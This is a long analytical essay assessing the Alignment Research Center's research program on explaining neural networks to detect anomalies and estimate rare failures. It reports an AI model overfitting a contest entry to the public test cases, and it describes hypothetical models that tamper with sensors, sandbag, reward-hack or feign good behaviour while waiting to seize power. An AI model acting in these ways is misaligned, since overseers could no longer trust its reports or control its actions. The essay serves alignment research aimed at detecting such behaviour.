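ARC's own post raises the most serious objection. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. Later a thief does try, and the AI stops the theft with a new defense. The diamond appears safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted data, so the detector may flag the defense just as it would flag tampering.

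One reply is that false alarms are tolerable for some purposes. If the aim is to catch a deceptive model, developers can give every flagged case extra scrutiny, even if some turn out to be harmless. A model restricted to familiar mechanisms might also find plans that no human could. But neither point is enough for someone who wants to know whether a novel plan really protects the diamond.

ARC's better answer uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops the thief with a clever defense, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, just as they did in the trusted cases. When the thief tampers with both sensors, they agree for a reason unrelated to the diamond. ARC therefore proposes looking for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading separately and for as little as possible of their agreement. If the AI stopped the thief,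 any such explanation has to include the fact that the diamond is safe, which already explains why the sensors agree. If the thief tampered with the sensors, the explanation can include the effect on each one and leave their agreement unexplained, so the detector flags the input.

Matolcsi describes a related idea from his time at ARC, which is to remove half of the AI's actions and check whether the cameras still agree. If the AI was tampering with several cameras, they will contradict each other. If it was honestly guarding the diamond, the thief may succeed, but the cameras will still agree. He calls this clever but sees several gaps. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and removing half of the actions it took to hire them wouldn't make the cameras disagree. The thief might also be attacking the cameras while the AI defends them. Removing half of the defense would then make the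 cameras disagree, and the detector would flag an honest AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this last problem and has no solution.

He also expects false alarms to be common, perhaps whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar drill, while his former colleagues expected them only in stranger situations. Neither side can show it is right, because there is no algorithm to try.

A related dispute concerns how broadly to define a mechanism. Filan suggested to Xu that an AI serving as a military command might face its first mutiny and need to think about things it had never considered. If the definition is broad enough to count this as the same general reasoning applied to a new problem, then a model that is always waiting for a chance to seize power is also doing the same thing on the day it acts. Matolcsi makes the same point about a scheming model, which does whatever helps it gain power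 both when it cooperates and when it stops. Xu called Filan's objection extremely valid. He hopes the right notion of mechanism resembles an algorithm for addition, which remains the same when the numbers are larger than any in training.

To avoid these questions, ARC has often studied an easier version in which a slow, trusted model can solve the same tasks as a fast, untrusted one. An anomaly is then a case where their answers would differ, and the detector has to flag it without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that this helps much. A trusted chess program might search every possible continuation, while the fast one immediately recognizes good moves. He can't imagine matching the two programs' parts to detect when the fast one loses on purpose.

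### Where ARC has left it

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) devoted about a third of its research to turning explanations into anomaly detectors. It worked on backdoors in models simple enough for covariance propagation to explain. In June 2026 Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, wrote that nobody had managed to turn the hope for such detectors into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He couldn't say how such a detector would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either.

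Winer still thinks that a working detector would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic that such a detector is possible. But anomaly detection is the only one of the five ingredients of ARC's plan that he lists as optional, and he describes it as "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on explaining why models perform well.

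## What stands between tiny networks and models trained on real data?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs an explanation of why a model performs well for both its anomaly detectors and its estimates of rare events, and it has long expected finding one to be the hardest step. Its 2022 post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into formalizing what an explanation is, finding explanations of important behaviors, and checking whether a given explanation accounts for a particular output. The post calls finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because only that part lacked a simple account of why it should be tractable.

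A model trained on real data also learns some things that are true only because the world happens to be that way, and nothing inside the network explains them. ARC can write down the distribution of inputs for a random network, but nobody can do this for real data.

### Explaining a network for the price of training it

Christiano's second bet, which he considers less than 50% likely to be right, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His evidence in *Returning to ARC* is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising facts and reliably explained them, both by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, and perhaps it could find their explanations too if someone knew how to set up the search.

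The history provides little evidence about relative effort, though. Explaining a pattern can take decades even when spotting it took an afternoon, while ARC needs the work of explaining a model to grow no faster than the work of training it. According to a reply on ARC's behalf under the same post, ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training does.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants the explaining algorithm to run alongside training and record structure as it forms, because obfuscation could hide that structure in the finished weights. ARC's proposed inductive step is a small update to the explanation π after each gradient step, which would keep the estimates accurate for the slightly changed weights. ARC wants π to be at most a constant factor longer than the weights partly because a computer has to update both at about the same speed.

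If this worked, whatever the model learned would also enter π. In the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 account of the plan, Winer gives the example of a model that learns which chemicals improve refrigerators but ruin the ozone layer. Even if a harmful plan relied on science that no person knows, the estimated chance of catastrophe would rise, because the estimator would have the same science. When people ask whether this amounts to training a second model that is honest by construction, Winer says that is very loosely correct. He expects developers to use the estimator to align an ordinary network and then deploy that network for economic reasons.

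Watching training only works if it starts at the beginning. Matolcsi asks what happens if ARC finishes developing its methods but a company no longer trains models from scratch and only adapts an old one. As he understood it, ARC thought this could make the plan fail, and that it might have to ask the company to start again. Most training also teaches the model to predict text, well before anyone trains it to be an assistant. An explanation built during that period has to account for the model's good predictions, and then be converted with little extra work into an explanation of, say, why the model never causes a catastrophe. Matolcsi grants that this is possible in theory, since the model's own abilities convert in the same way, but he finds the prospect daunting.

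### Structure plus noise

Wu and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could describe the weights during training using an approach like the mathematician Terence Tao's "structure versus randomness". It would treat the weights as a structured part that training selected to lower the loss, plus a random part. The estimate for twin primes has the same form. It accounts for divisibility by each small prime and treats whatever is left as random.

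An invented example shows what the estimator would gain. Take a layer with 256 activations, and suppose every third-order cumulant among them has the same value κ. The third-order cumulant of a unit in the next layer is then

$$\kappa\,\big(w_1+w_2+\cdots+w_{256}\big)^3,$$

where the w's are that unit's weights. Random weights of the usual size, about 0.09, add up to about 1.4 in either direction, and the cube of that is about 3. Now let training add 0.03 to every weight in the layer. No single weight looks unusual, but the sum is now about 7.7 and its cube about 450. An estimator designed for random weights might drop this term as too small to matter. If π states that every weight is 0.03 plus noise, the estimator knows to keep the term, and it can go on treating the noise as random.

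The same fact makes the weights easier to compress. Someone who expects them to average 0.03 instead of 0 can record each one with about 0.08 fewer bits. Over the layer's 65,536 weights this saves about 5,400 bits, far more than it takes to write down the number 0.03.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center sketched a general method along these lines. It would start with an estimator that needs no explanation but works only on programs that can't be made much shorter. For any other network, π would be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the network and then runs it. The estimator would check that π does this, then analyze π instead of the weights. The center hopes that any structure big enough to cause errors in the estimate also makes a shorter description possible, so that the shortest possible π would contain no such structure.

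The sketch leaves open whether an algorithm could find such a π in time. Training might reach weights with some special structure long before any search found the matching compression. By May 2026 the Alignment Research Center also thought the idea doesn't quite work as stated. Suppose a network first applies a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse, to its own weights, and everything else it does depends on the result. That result might have a lot of structure even though the weights look like noise. Compressing the weights would then miss that structure, and the estimator would need a compression of the result.

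### AlphaZero in a few pages of code

A description can also be short and still take too long to use. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned by playing against itself, with no training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed therefore determine all its weights, and a short program can contain all three. AlphaZero is thus very simple by the standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. But an estimator would have to repeat the whole training run to learn anything from that program, and the matching sampling principle allows it only as much time as sampling would take.

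Winer tentatively suggests that π could be a series of programs, starting with a short but very slow one, with each later program longer and faster than the last. He also wants them to describe structure and leave out noise, which calls for a different measure, called sophistication. Sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object is a typical member. A random string has about the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity but almost no sophistication, because "it's random" covers everything important about it. In the example of the shifted weights, the 0.03 is structure and the 65,536 deviations from it are noise. No algorithm can compute either measure exactly, but versions that limit the programs' running time are computable.

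A short program that would recreate a network looks a lot like a record of how training created it. Winer suspects the two are connected but says ARC doesn't fully understand how.

Christiano also says that this part of the agenda has "a lot of half-baked thoughts", because ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". The network with 10 weights doesn't count, since people explained it by hand after training. The closest example is the work on wide networks with a trained last layer, where ARC believes an algorithm could learn the explanation during training but hadn't finished working out how to use it. Christiano describes his second bet as a hypothesis about scaling laws, meaning how the effort of explaining grows with the effort of finding. Nobody has yet produced a single data point for this relationship.

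### Why does "Obama" follow "Barack"?

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended Matolcsi's posts to readers wanting to understand the objections to ARC's plans. Matolcsi's biggest fear about finding explanations is what he and ARC call empirical regularities.

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, follows the word "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election, the economy at the time and the previous government's decisions, but GPT-2 contains none of that. An explanation of the network can include only the fact that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training data.

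But if an explanation may contain brute facts, someone has to decide which ones to allow. Suppose a model behaves nicely in every test where the prompt asks it to. An explanation could record this as another brute fact, but the record would be just as accurate for a model that behaves nicely because it is waiting for a chance to take power. Matolcsi asks where ARC would draw the line between "Barack Obama" and a pattern complicated enough to conceal deception.

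While he worked there, ARC's answer was to draw no sharp line. A score would measure how important it is to explain each thing, and an algorithm with a fixed amount of compute would start with whatever was important and easy to explain. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" would serve as a kind of axiom. The algorithm would improve its score by breaking the claim that the model behaves nicely in tests into smaller claims, such as that the model wants power and that pretending to be nice helps it get power.

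Matolcsi calls the problem of allocating this budget well capacity allocation, and he doubts that anyone can solve it. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and use both facts, without having learned that they are related. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But a score that rewards the better explanation would lead the algorithm to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned. Such discoveries could take arbitrarily more compute than training did, and the budget might run out before the algorithm reached anything related to deception.

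In Matolcsi's view, ignoring the outside world and explaining only the model's own thinking wouldn't solve this. Human psychology is full of patterns whose causes people don't know, and he expects the same of AI systems. ARC also considered starting from a catastrophe detector and working backwards to the parts of the model that affect its output, but he says ARC had no plan for doing so.

A commenter on Matolcsi's post defended the idea of a score by comparing it to ordinary training. In lowering the loss, gradient descent memorizes that Obama follows Barack but finds a general rule about falling fruit, without any instruction about which to do. A good score for explanations would only have to make the same choices. On this view, deception would never count as a brute fact, because a model does it deliberately. Matolcsi answered that gradient descent has an easier task. It only has to find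 a model that predicts well, whether or not that model is scheming. An explanation has to reveal the scheming even when it doesn't affect performance, while leaving out the countless other things that don't affect performance. He seems right that the comparison with training doesn't show how one score could do both.

An ARC researcher conceded part of the objection in the same discussion. They had hoped that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would be useful even if the problem of regularities remained unsolved. After talking to others, they agreed that no realistic application to alignment can avoid that problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

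### The 2026 reply: explain every computation

Christiano returned to the objection in a 2026 comment, after ARC had changed its position. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC still expected to accept some logical facts as regularities, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. Christiano says this was scary because an explanation that could assume the value of a queen might also assume that the model tells the truth.

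ARC now holds that it must explain everything in a purely computational system. Christiano's example is a chess network that becomes 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent when it loses its queen. By this standard, ARC should be able to deduce that figure from the two players and the rules, more accurately than by playing many games. An explanation may take facts as given only if they are about data from an unknown source.

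This answers the question of where to draw the line. ARC may learn facts about the data, such as that assistants in the training text are usually polite. But a particular model's politeness is the result of a computation, so ARC has to derive it from the weights and what it has learned about the data. Christiano also explains why facts about the model shouldn't get learned as if they were facts about the data. In principle, the data could come from a process that discards every input on which model M would misbehave. But a description of that process would have to include M, so it would be about as complicated as M, and no sensible learner would settle on it. By contrast, a handful of parameters is enough to capture the fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". ARC therefore wants a very long list of simple facts like that one, from which it can derive how well the model performs.

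The apple and Moon examples are harder to answer. Both involve facts about the environment, which ARC would learn the way the model did, by predicting data. Christiano grants that this leaves a choice about which facts to learn. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, which he thinks would cover at least everything the model could have learned. But Matolcsi was worried about learning far more than the model has learned, and the extra work that would take. A learner with about the same capacity as the model, trained on the same data, would probably learn about as much, but nobody has tried this.

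ARC no longer tries to choose which obscure facts about a model's own workings to explain. Its explanation is supposed to capture all the structure that training put into the network, and the estimator handles the endless unstructured detail by computing for longer. ARC therefore no longer needs a score that ranks what is worth explaining, but it has to explain far more. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. Much of the capacity problem has become the problem of finding a complete explanation using about as much compute as training did.

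The advantage of switching to a chess network is that if ARC fails to explain it, the unexplained part can't be put down to an empirical regularity. But removing the real data may not make the network much easier to explain. According to the reply on ARC's behalf under *Returning to ARC*, the mechanistic part of explaining a chess program should be just as hard as it would be for a language model.

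### Inputs from an unknown source

ARC's results so far are for inputs that follow a known formula, such as independent normal numbers. The messages people send a chatbot don't follow one, so a developer has only examples and must count them to find out how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice.

Counting is a form of sampling, which ARC forbids when studying a model. Winer justifies allowing it for data on the grounds that gradient descent has pushed the model's weights hard toward behavior that looks good to people, and quite possibly toward behavior that fools them. The process that generates the data has had no such pressure, unless someone has deliberately poisoned the data. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the data from examples, as long as it deduces what the model does with them.

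He illustrates this with inputs that are single numbers from a bell curve whose variance is known and whose mean is not. Given T examples, one could run them all through a function f and average the results. Or one could use the examples only to estimate the mean, and then calculate the average of f over the whole fitted curve. Let s be the standard deviation of the inputs and σ that of f's output, and let m(μ) be the average output when the inputs have mean μ. The typical errors are

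$$\text{averaging the outputs: }\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},\qquad \text{fitting the curve: }\frac{s\,|m'(\mu)|}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Both shrink at the same rate as T grows, but the second starts lower unless the graph of f is a straight line. How much lower depends on f. For 1,000 examples with variance 1 and a true mean of 0, the errors come out as follows:

| Quantity to estimate | True value | Error from averaging | Error from fitting |
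|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ReLU(x) | 0.399 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Chance that x is above 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00116 | 0.00014 |
| Chance that x is above 5 | 0.00000029 | 0.000017 | 0.00000005 |

There is hardly any difference for the ordinary average. In the last row, a thousand examples would almost certainly contain no case, but the fitted curve gives the probability to within about 16%.

Winer says that all of the gain comes from knowing in advance that the inputs follow a bell curve, and that nothing deep is happening here. Suppose the inputs instead follow a logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. With the same mean and variance, it produces values above 5 about 400 times as often. An estimator that assumed a bell curve would underestimate the probability of those values by that factor, however many examples it was given. A wrong assumption about the data therefore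 does the most damage with rare events, which are also where the method helps most.

ARC therefore needs a family of distributions broad enough to include something close to the real one. Winer mentions normal distributions with unknown covariances, and the outputs of an image-style generative model with random weights. He reports that ARC can often beat sampling once it has assumed such a family. He also says ARC has spent very little time on these problems, though it once didn't know how to approach them and now has a series of bounded technical questions to work on. The closest experiment on real data is by Fischer and others, whose work Wu and colleagues build on. It used separate averages and covariances for the images of each handwritten digit. A few such statistics describe small pictures of ten digits fairly well, but they would leave out most of what matters in a conversation.

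Another option is to let a generative network supply the inputs. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, one network turns random noise into pictures of animals and a second network classifies them. Together they form a single network whose input is noise, so the problem can again be stated formally. If a catastrophe detector is added at the end, the chance of a catastrophe also becomes a purely mathematical quantity.

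Matolcsi objected that this only moves the problem to the generator, which learned from real data and must itself be explained. A commenter suggested explaining the generator while it trains, like any other model, which would add only a modest amount of work. Matolcsi agreed that the extra work would be modest but said the difficulty would remain, because explaining the generator would mean dealing with the same regularities. Matolcsi's argument is stronger. A generator makes the estimation problem precise, but how well the resulting estimate applies to real users depends on how well the generator imitates them.

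### Calculators, search engines and hired help

Many models now run code, search the web and talk to people, so their performance depends partly on things outside their weights. A model that uses Python gets most of its problems right partly because the Python interpreter works, and no analysis of the weights can establish that. Matolcsi never understood how ARC's usual standard, knowing as much as the model knows, fitted with its insistence on explaining the model's real accuracy rather than the accuracy the model expects.

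Christiano replies that ARC does want to explain the real accuracy, and that facts about tools belong in the explanation. One such fact might be that typing an expression into the calculator gives the right result. ARC would learn these facts with the same flexible methods that train models, and judge them by how well they predict what happens. Part of every explanation will therefore consist of learned guesses about the world, which can fail when the world changes. Christiano accepts this in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, where he writes that these hypotheses do need to generalize well. ARC's contribution would be to keep these guesses separate from the analysis of the model, so that the model's own behavior no longer has to be guessed.

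Keeping them apart is hardest when the outside world contains other agents. Matolcsi points out that people explain much of ordinary life by assuming that somebody competent wants it to happen. A customer can expect food on the shelves tomorrow because the shop's employees are good at their jobs, without knowing about the trucks. In a world full of agents, a compact explanation of almost anything will take shortcuts like this. Such a shortcut would be disastrous for the diamond in the vault, because "a very capable AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

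ARC can refuse that shortcut for the model whose training it watched, but not for people the model hires or a new AI system it builds. Winer's reason for trusting ordinary data doesn't cover them either, since a new AI system may itself have learned to look good. Christiano agrees with Matolcsi here. He writes that if an AI builds another AI to do its job, both people and the AI that built it will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC would offer its methods to AI researchers as it does to human ones, but it doesn't promise that an aligned system's successors will also be aligned.

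## Which results would count for or against the program?

In his 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano wrote that if ARC fails, problems will probably already appear in well-defined computational settings, such as a Python interpreter, where the failure can't be blamed on unknown data. If he is right, observers can learn a lot about the research program long before anyone tries to explain a chatbot. Several other people, inside and outside ARC, have also said in advance which results would impress or worry them.

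### Forecasts and commitments

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. A footnote defines those goals as finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including for models trained on real-world data. ARC would also have to be able to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't answer, but that ought to be easy for anyone who understood the model.

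He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Yet he estimates that ARC's next few years of work will lower that risk overall by only something like 0.4 percentage points, from 20% to 19.6%. With a 10% chance of success, this means that success would lower the risk by at most four percentage points. The figure is so small partly because he regards ARC as a backup plan. He guesses there is only a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

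Christiano also wrote that if ARC fails, there is "a significant probability" of finding out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. Because he gave only a probability, the lack of a clear result by September 2027 would not prove him wrong.

In 2025, Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan works at about 0%, though he admitted he was nervous about saying so. He said his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. Christiano's estimate is at the bottom of that range, even after what ARC called its fastest year of progress. However, the older estimates may not have had the same deadline.

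Matolcsi expects the program to produce a useful by-product at most, just as attempts to reverse-engineer networks produced the sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding meaningful directions in a network's activations. If ARC found one method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, he would be very surprised and would start to hope that it could work in realistic cases. An explanation for a single task would impress him too, but he would want to study the details before changing his mind much.

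Hilton set a lower standard for success than Christiano. He would count a formal framework for heuristic arguments as a success if ARC could convincingly apply it to neural networks, even if rare-event estimation and anomaly detection both failed.

In the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 account, Winer wrote that, for networks with structure in their weights, good toy examples would be "a huge win" and "continued failure will be a huge red flag". He didn't say how long the failure would have to continue to count as a red flag.

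ARC also said that its whole agenda depends partly on its belief in its formal no-coincidence conjecture. If the conjecture were refuted, ARC said, it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction. However, it hadn't worked on the conjecture directly for a while.

### Goals and deliveries

| Goal, and when ARC stated it | What existed by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A general estimator with six desirable properties (2022) | None; covariance propagation has five of the six |
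| Detectors for good-looking outputs with unusual causes (2022) | No precise conjecture, and no detector that uses an explanation |
| A verifier for surprising circuits (2023, published in 2025) | Neither a proof nor a refutation of the conjecture that one exists |
| An automatic search for the explanation with the least surprise (2024) | Surprise counted by hand for a toy circuit and a network with 10 weights |
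| Estimates of rare outputs in language models (2024) | Rough estimates for single tokens in small models, all of which rely on sampling |
| Matching sampling on random networks (2025) | Proofs for wide networks of fixed depth, gains of up to about 1,000 times in experiments, and losses on deep, narrow networks |
| Matching sampling when only the last layer is trained (2025) | Partial theory |
| Matching sampling on the AlgZoo networks (January 2026) | Explanations made by hand for 10 and 32 weights, and none for 432 |
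| Explaining everything that training put into a network, for about the cost of training (2026) | No non-trivial example |
| Handling inputs from an unknown source (2026) | Gains over sampling once ARC assumes a family of distributions |

ARC has delivered most where the weights are random. Where training selected the weights, either people did the explaining or the method needed samples.

Before developers can train a model against an estimate, ARC's plan also requires a mathematically defined score for good behavior, which its published results hardly address. Winer favors a system that helps users according to their current preferences and leaves hard questions to their future judgment. Training would have to reward the system for improving the world, not for persuading users that the world had improved, which he considers a real technical problem. He calls this the most neglected part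 of the agenda and says ARC won't be able to test techniques for it for years.

### Did changing goals sharpen the program or shelter it?

The favorable reading is that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) replaced untestable goals with testable ones. A researcher working from the 2022 list of properties could go years without learning that an idea was wrong, whereas an attempt to beat sampling produces a measurable result. When ARC announced the change in 2025, it also said the new goal was more directly tied to useful applications. The change soon revealed flaws in cumulant propagation that ARC had missed since 2022. It also led to public defeats, including the first phase of ARC's own contest and the counterexample from OpenAI's model. ARC has since given up the option of blaming empirical regularities for failures in purely computational settings. Christiano welcomed this because it should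 help ARC either succeed or fail faster.

A skeptic would point to the goals in the top half of the table, most of which ARC moved on from without declaring any of them a failure. Anomaly detection went from a central purpose to an optional one, although on an undated page ARC still gives identifying when a new input may lead to anomalous behavior as the reason for formalizing explanations. The program's underlying belief is also very hard to test, because if a heuristic argument fails, ARC holds that a better one exists and sets no limit on how long the search may take.

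ARC's goals haven't always become more specific. In a discussion of ARC's 2024 overview, a commenter compared its reliance on heuristic arguments to Wolfram's belief that simple programs called cellular automata will lead to a theory of all physics. An ARC researcher replied that ARC had been moving toward a looser idea of explanation because it had focused too much on a very particular one. That may have been wise, but a looser idea is easier to satisfy. A year later, the matching sampling principle made the goal more specific again.

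Both readings seem right about different parts of the program. ARC's next step has become much easier to test, but the later steps that would make a model safer are about as vague as before. Dropping an approach that isn't working is normal in research. The concern would be smaller if ARC said, before starting on a goal, which result would make it stop. It has done this for individual methods, which it is prepared to abandon if they scale worse than training, but not for the program as a whole.

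### Four tests of contact with real models

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now works directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress empirically. ARC has taken the opposite approach, accepting less empirical feedback to pursue a more ambitious goal, so it needs another way to find out whether its methods apply to models people use.

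A success would be stronger evidence for the program if the network had been trained for another purpose. Otherwise researchers can choose a network that suits their method, as the contest's organizers did when they made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2. Game-playing programs would be good candidates, because the rules of the games are known exactly. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a reader suggested the chess program Leela Chess Zero and KataGo, a superhuman Go program whose network is fairly small because a search algorithm helps choose the moves.

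According to the reply on ARC's behalf, an explanation of a chess program should help predict how often the program wins and also help find positions where it fails. The explanation would identify the conditions that good play depends on, and researchers could then violate them. If the program deliberately played badly in some situations, the estimator wouldn't show that this was deliberate, but the estimated chance of winning should drop. An outside group could test this by secretly training a copy of the program to lose on purpose in one rare kind of position.

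**It would count for the program if its method beat the best competing method at equal compute.** Plain sampling is often a weak baseline. In the contest's first phase, a team improved on it sevenfold just by choosing the inputs well. According to *Returning to ARC*, ARC itself makes the stronger conjecture that mechanistic estimates improve in accuracy faster than the best empirical method does on every problem.

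A fair comparison has to include the cost of finding the explanation. Suppose finding it takes E operations, each estimate then takes G operations, and the best rival needs R operations for equal accuracy. The explanation pays for itself after

$$q=\frac{E}{R-G}$$

questions. If E is 10²⁰, R is 10¹⁵ and G is 10¹⁴, that is about 110,000 questions. Someone who wants a single failure rate should then use the rival method. Someone who needs a new estimate at every step of training might easily ask that many questions, which is the use ARC has in mind.

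The commenter who brought up Wolfram objected to this kind of standard, arguing that it would have denied Darwin credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops. The commenter would rather judge a theory by whether it makes principled predictions that could turn out false. This is a good defense of basic research, but it helps ARC less, because ARC's central prediction is that its estimates will beat those of rival methods.

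**Outsiders should be able to repeat the result on new networks.** ATLAS, the private program that reportedly explains the 432-weight network, fails this test, as do the contest entries whose methods remain secret. The networks should be new because a method can match a single known accuracy by luck or by being adjusted to fit it.

For everyone to recognize a failure, ARC and its critics would have to agree before the test on a deadline, a compute budget and a way to score the answers. The scoring is crucial for rare outputs, where changing the loss function reversed the ranking of the same methods. Someone other than ARC should hold the true answers. Because those answers must be known, the test can only cover events that brute force can measure, and it couldn't check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸.

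### Signs to look for, in order

A forecast of 10% is hard to embarrass, because it expects failure nine times out of ten. Intermediate results can say more. A result is informative if it is much more likely in a world where the program eventually works than in one where it doesn't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that some milestone has an 80% chance of being reached by August 2027 if the program will eventually work and a 20% chance if it won't. Someone who starts at 10% should then move to

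$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2}\approx 31\%$$

if ARC reaches the milestone, and to about 3% if it doesn't.

These results would count in the program's favor, with the strongest first:

1. ARC estimates the rate of a rare failure from a language model's weights, rivals with the same compute miss it, and a long count by someone else confirms the rate. This would show that the methods work on models trained on real data, for the purpose ARC cares about most.
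2. An estimator detects that a chess or Go program is losing on purpose, without playing out the games. This would show that an explanation can capture a hidden change of behavior, at least where the rules are known.
3. One algorithm explains AlgZoo networks trained on several different tasks and still works when someone retrains them. This would show that a computer can find explanations, and it is the result that Matolcsi said would surprise him.
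4. ARC fully understands one non-trivial kind of trained structure, perhaps in wide networks with a trained last layer. This would be Winer's huge win. It would show that an estimator can use structure once someone has found it, but not how much the search costs in general.
5. A mechanistic method beats sampling on random transformers or random recurrent networks. Winer thinks ARC could hand such problems to academics. A success would extend the base case and leave trained networks as open as before.

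And these would count against it:

1. Over a series of larger and larger networks, the cost of explaining grows faster than the cost of training. If it grew as the 1.2th power of training compute, a millionfold larger training run would make explaining 16 times more expensive relative to training. With a power of 1.5, the factor would be 1,000. This would refute Christiano's second bet for the method in question, and several such methods would make the bet itself look bad.
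2. An estimator loses badly to sampling even when it has a complete and correct description of the network's structure. Researchers could test this on networks they built by hand. A better search for explanations wouldn't help, because the fault would lie with the estimator or with the matching sampling principle.
3. August 2027 passes and ARC still doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial kind of trained structure. This is Winer's red flag with a date attached, which he didn't choose. It would suggest that the second bet is failing at its easiest point.
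4. Someone refutes the no-coincidence conjecture. This would weaken the first bet, that explanations always exist. It comes this low because the circuits in a refutation might look nothing like anything that training produces.
5. ARC adopts another new goal without saying what it learned from the old one. This would be weak evidence by itself, but it would favor the skeptical reading of the table.

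Another record on random networks of the shape used in the contest's Phase 2 should change few people's views of the program, since outsiders have already beaten plain sampling there by a wide margin. A good anomaly detector that doesn't use an explanation, such as the one by Keenan and colleagues, could be very useful, but it would also provide little evidence for or against heuristic arguments.

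### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can now settle well-known open problems in mathematics. Fortune (2026) reports that progress sped up in mid-2025, when models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, and in July Levent Alpöge announced that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Others had verified the result by the next morning. Also in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open for more than 50 years. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt told the model not to give up.

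Any part of ARC's agenda that someone can state as a theorem might therefore be settled quickly. Extending the proofs for random networks to ReLU is an obvious candidate. Other parts can't yet be settled this way, because nobody has defined "mechanistic" or written down a precise conjecture about anomaly detection.

The new provers also make a lack of progress more informative. A few years ago, a well-posed problem could stay open at ARC because only a few people were working on it. If a problem stays open now after strong AI systems have tried hard to solve it, that is better evidence that it is extremely difficult or that the hoped-for answer is false.

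ARC wants to automate its own work "as quickly as possible". In August 2026 its researchers were already using AI extensively, and *Returning to ARC* advertised for an automation lead to build better tools and get access to models and compute.

Christiano doesn't expect AI systems that can do research to make human preparation unnecessary. He worries that their conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and that people may not understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas fast enough to trust them. These problems should be smaller for projects that people have already broken down into clear tasks. By this argument, ARC could be useful just by stating its problem precisely enough to hand over to AI systems, though it would be easy to claim that success without testing it.

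Automated work on estimators also needs careful grading. A machine can check a Lean proof, but an estimator has to be tested on networks, and in the contest GPT-5.5 fitted one entrant's program to the public test cases. Testing on fresh networks solves this problem for ordinary averages. For very rare events the true answer is usually unavailable, so people would have to trust an AI-written estimator with little ability to check it.

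There may be little time to get these results. In September 2026 Christiano thought the full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years. In Patel's interview two months later, he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. That year ends in November 2027, only three months after the period in which he thinks ARC might learn that it has failed, and before ARC could test the parts of its plan that Winer expects to take years. Christiano also thought that no current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that the main hope was for AI systems to find a solution along the way.
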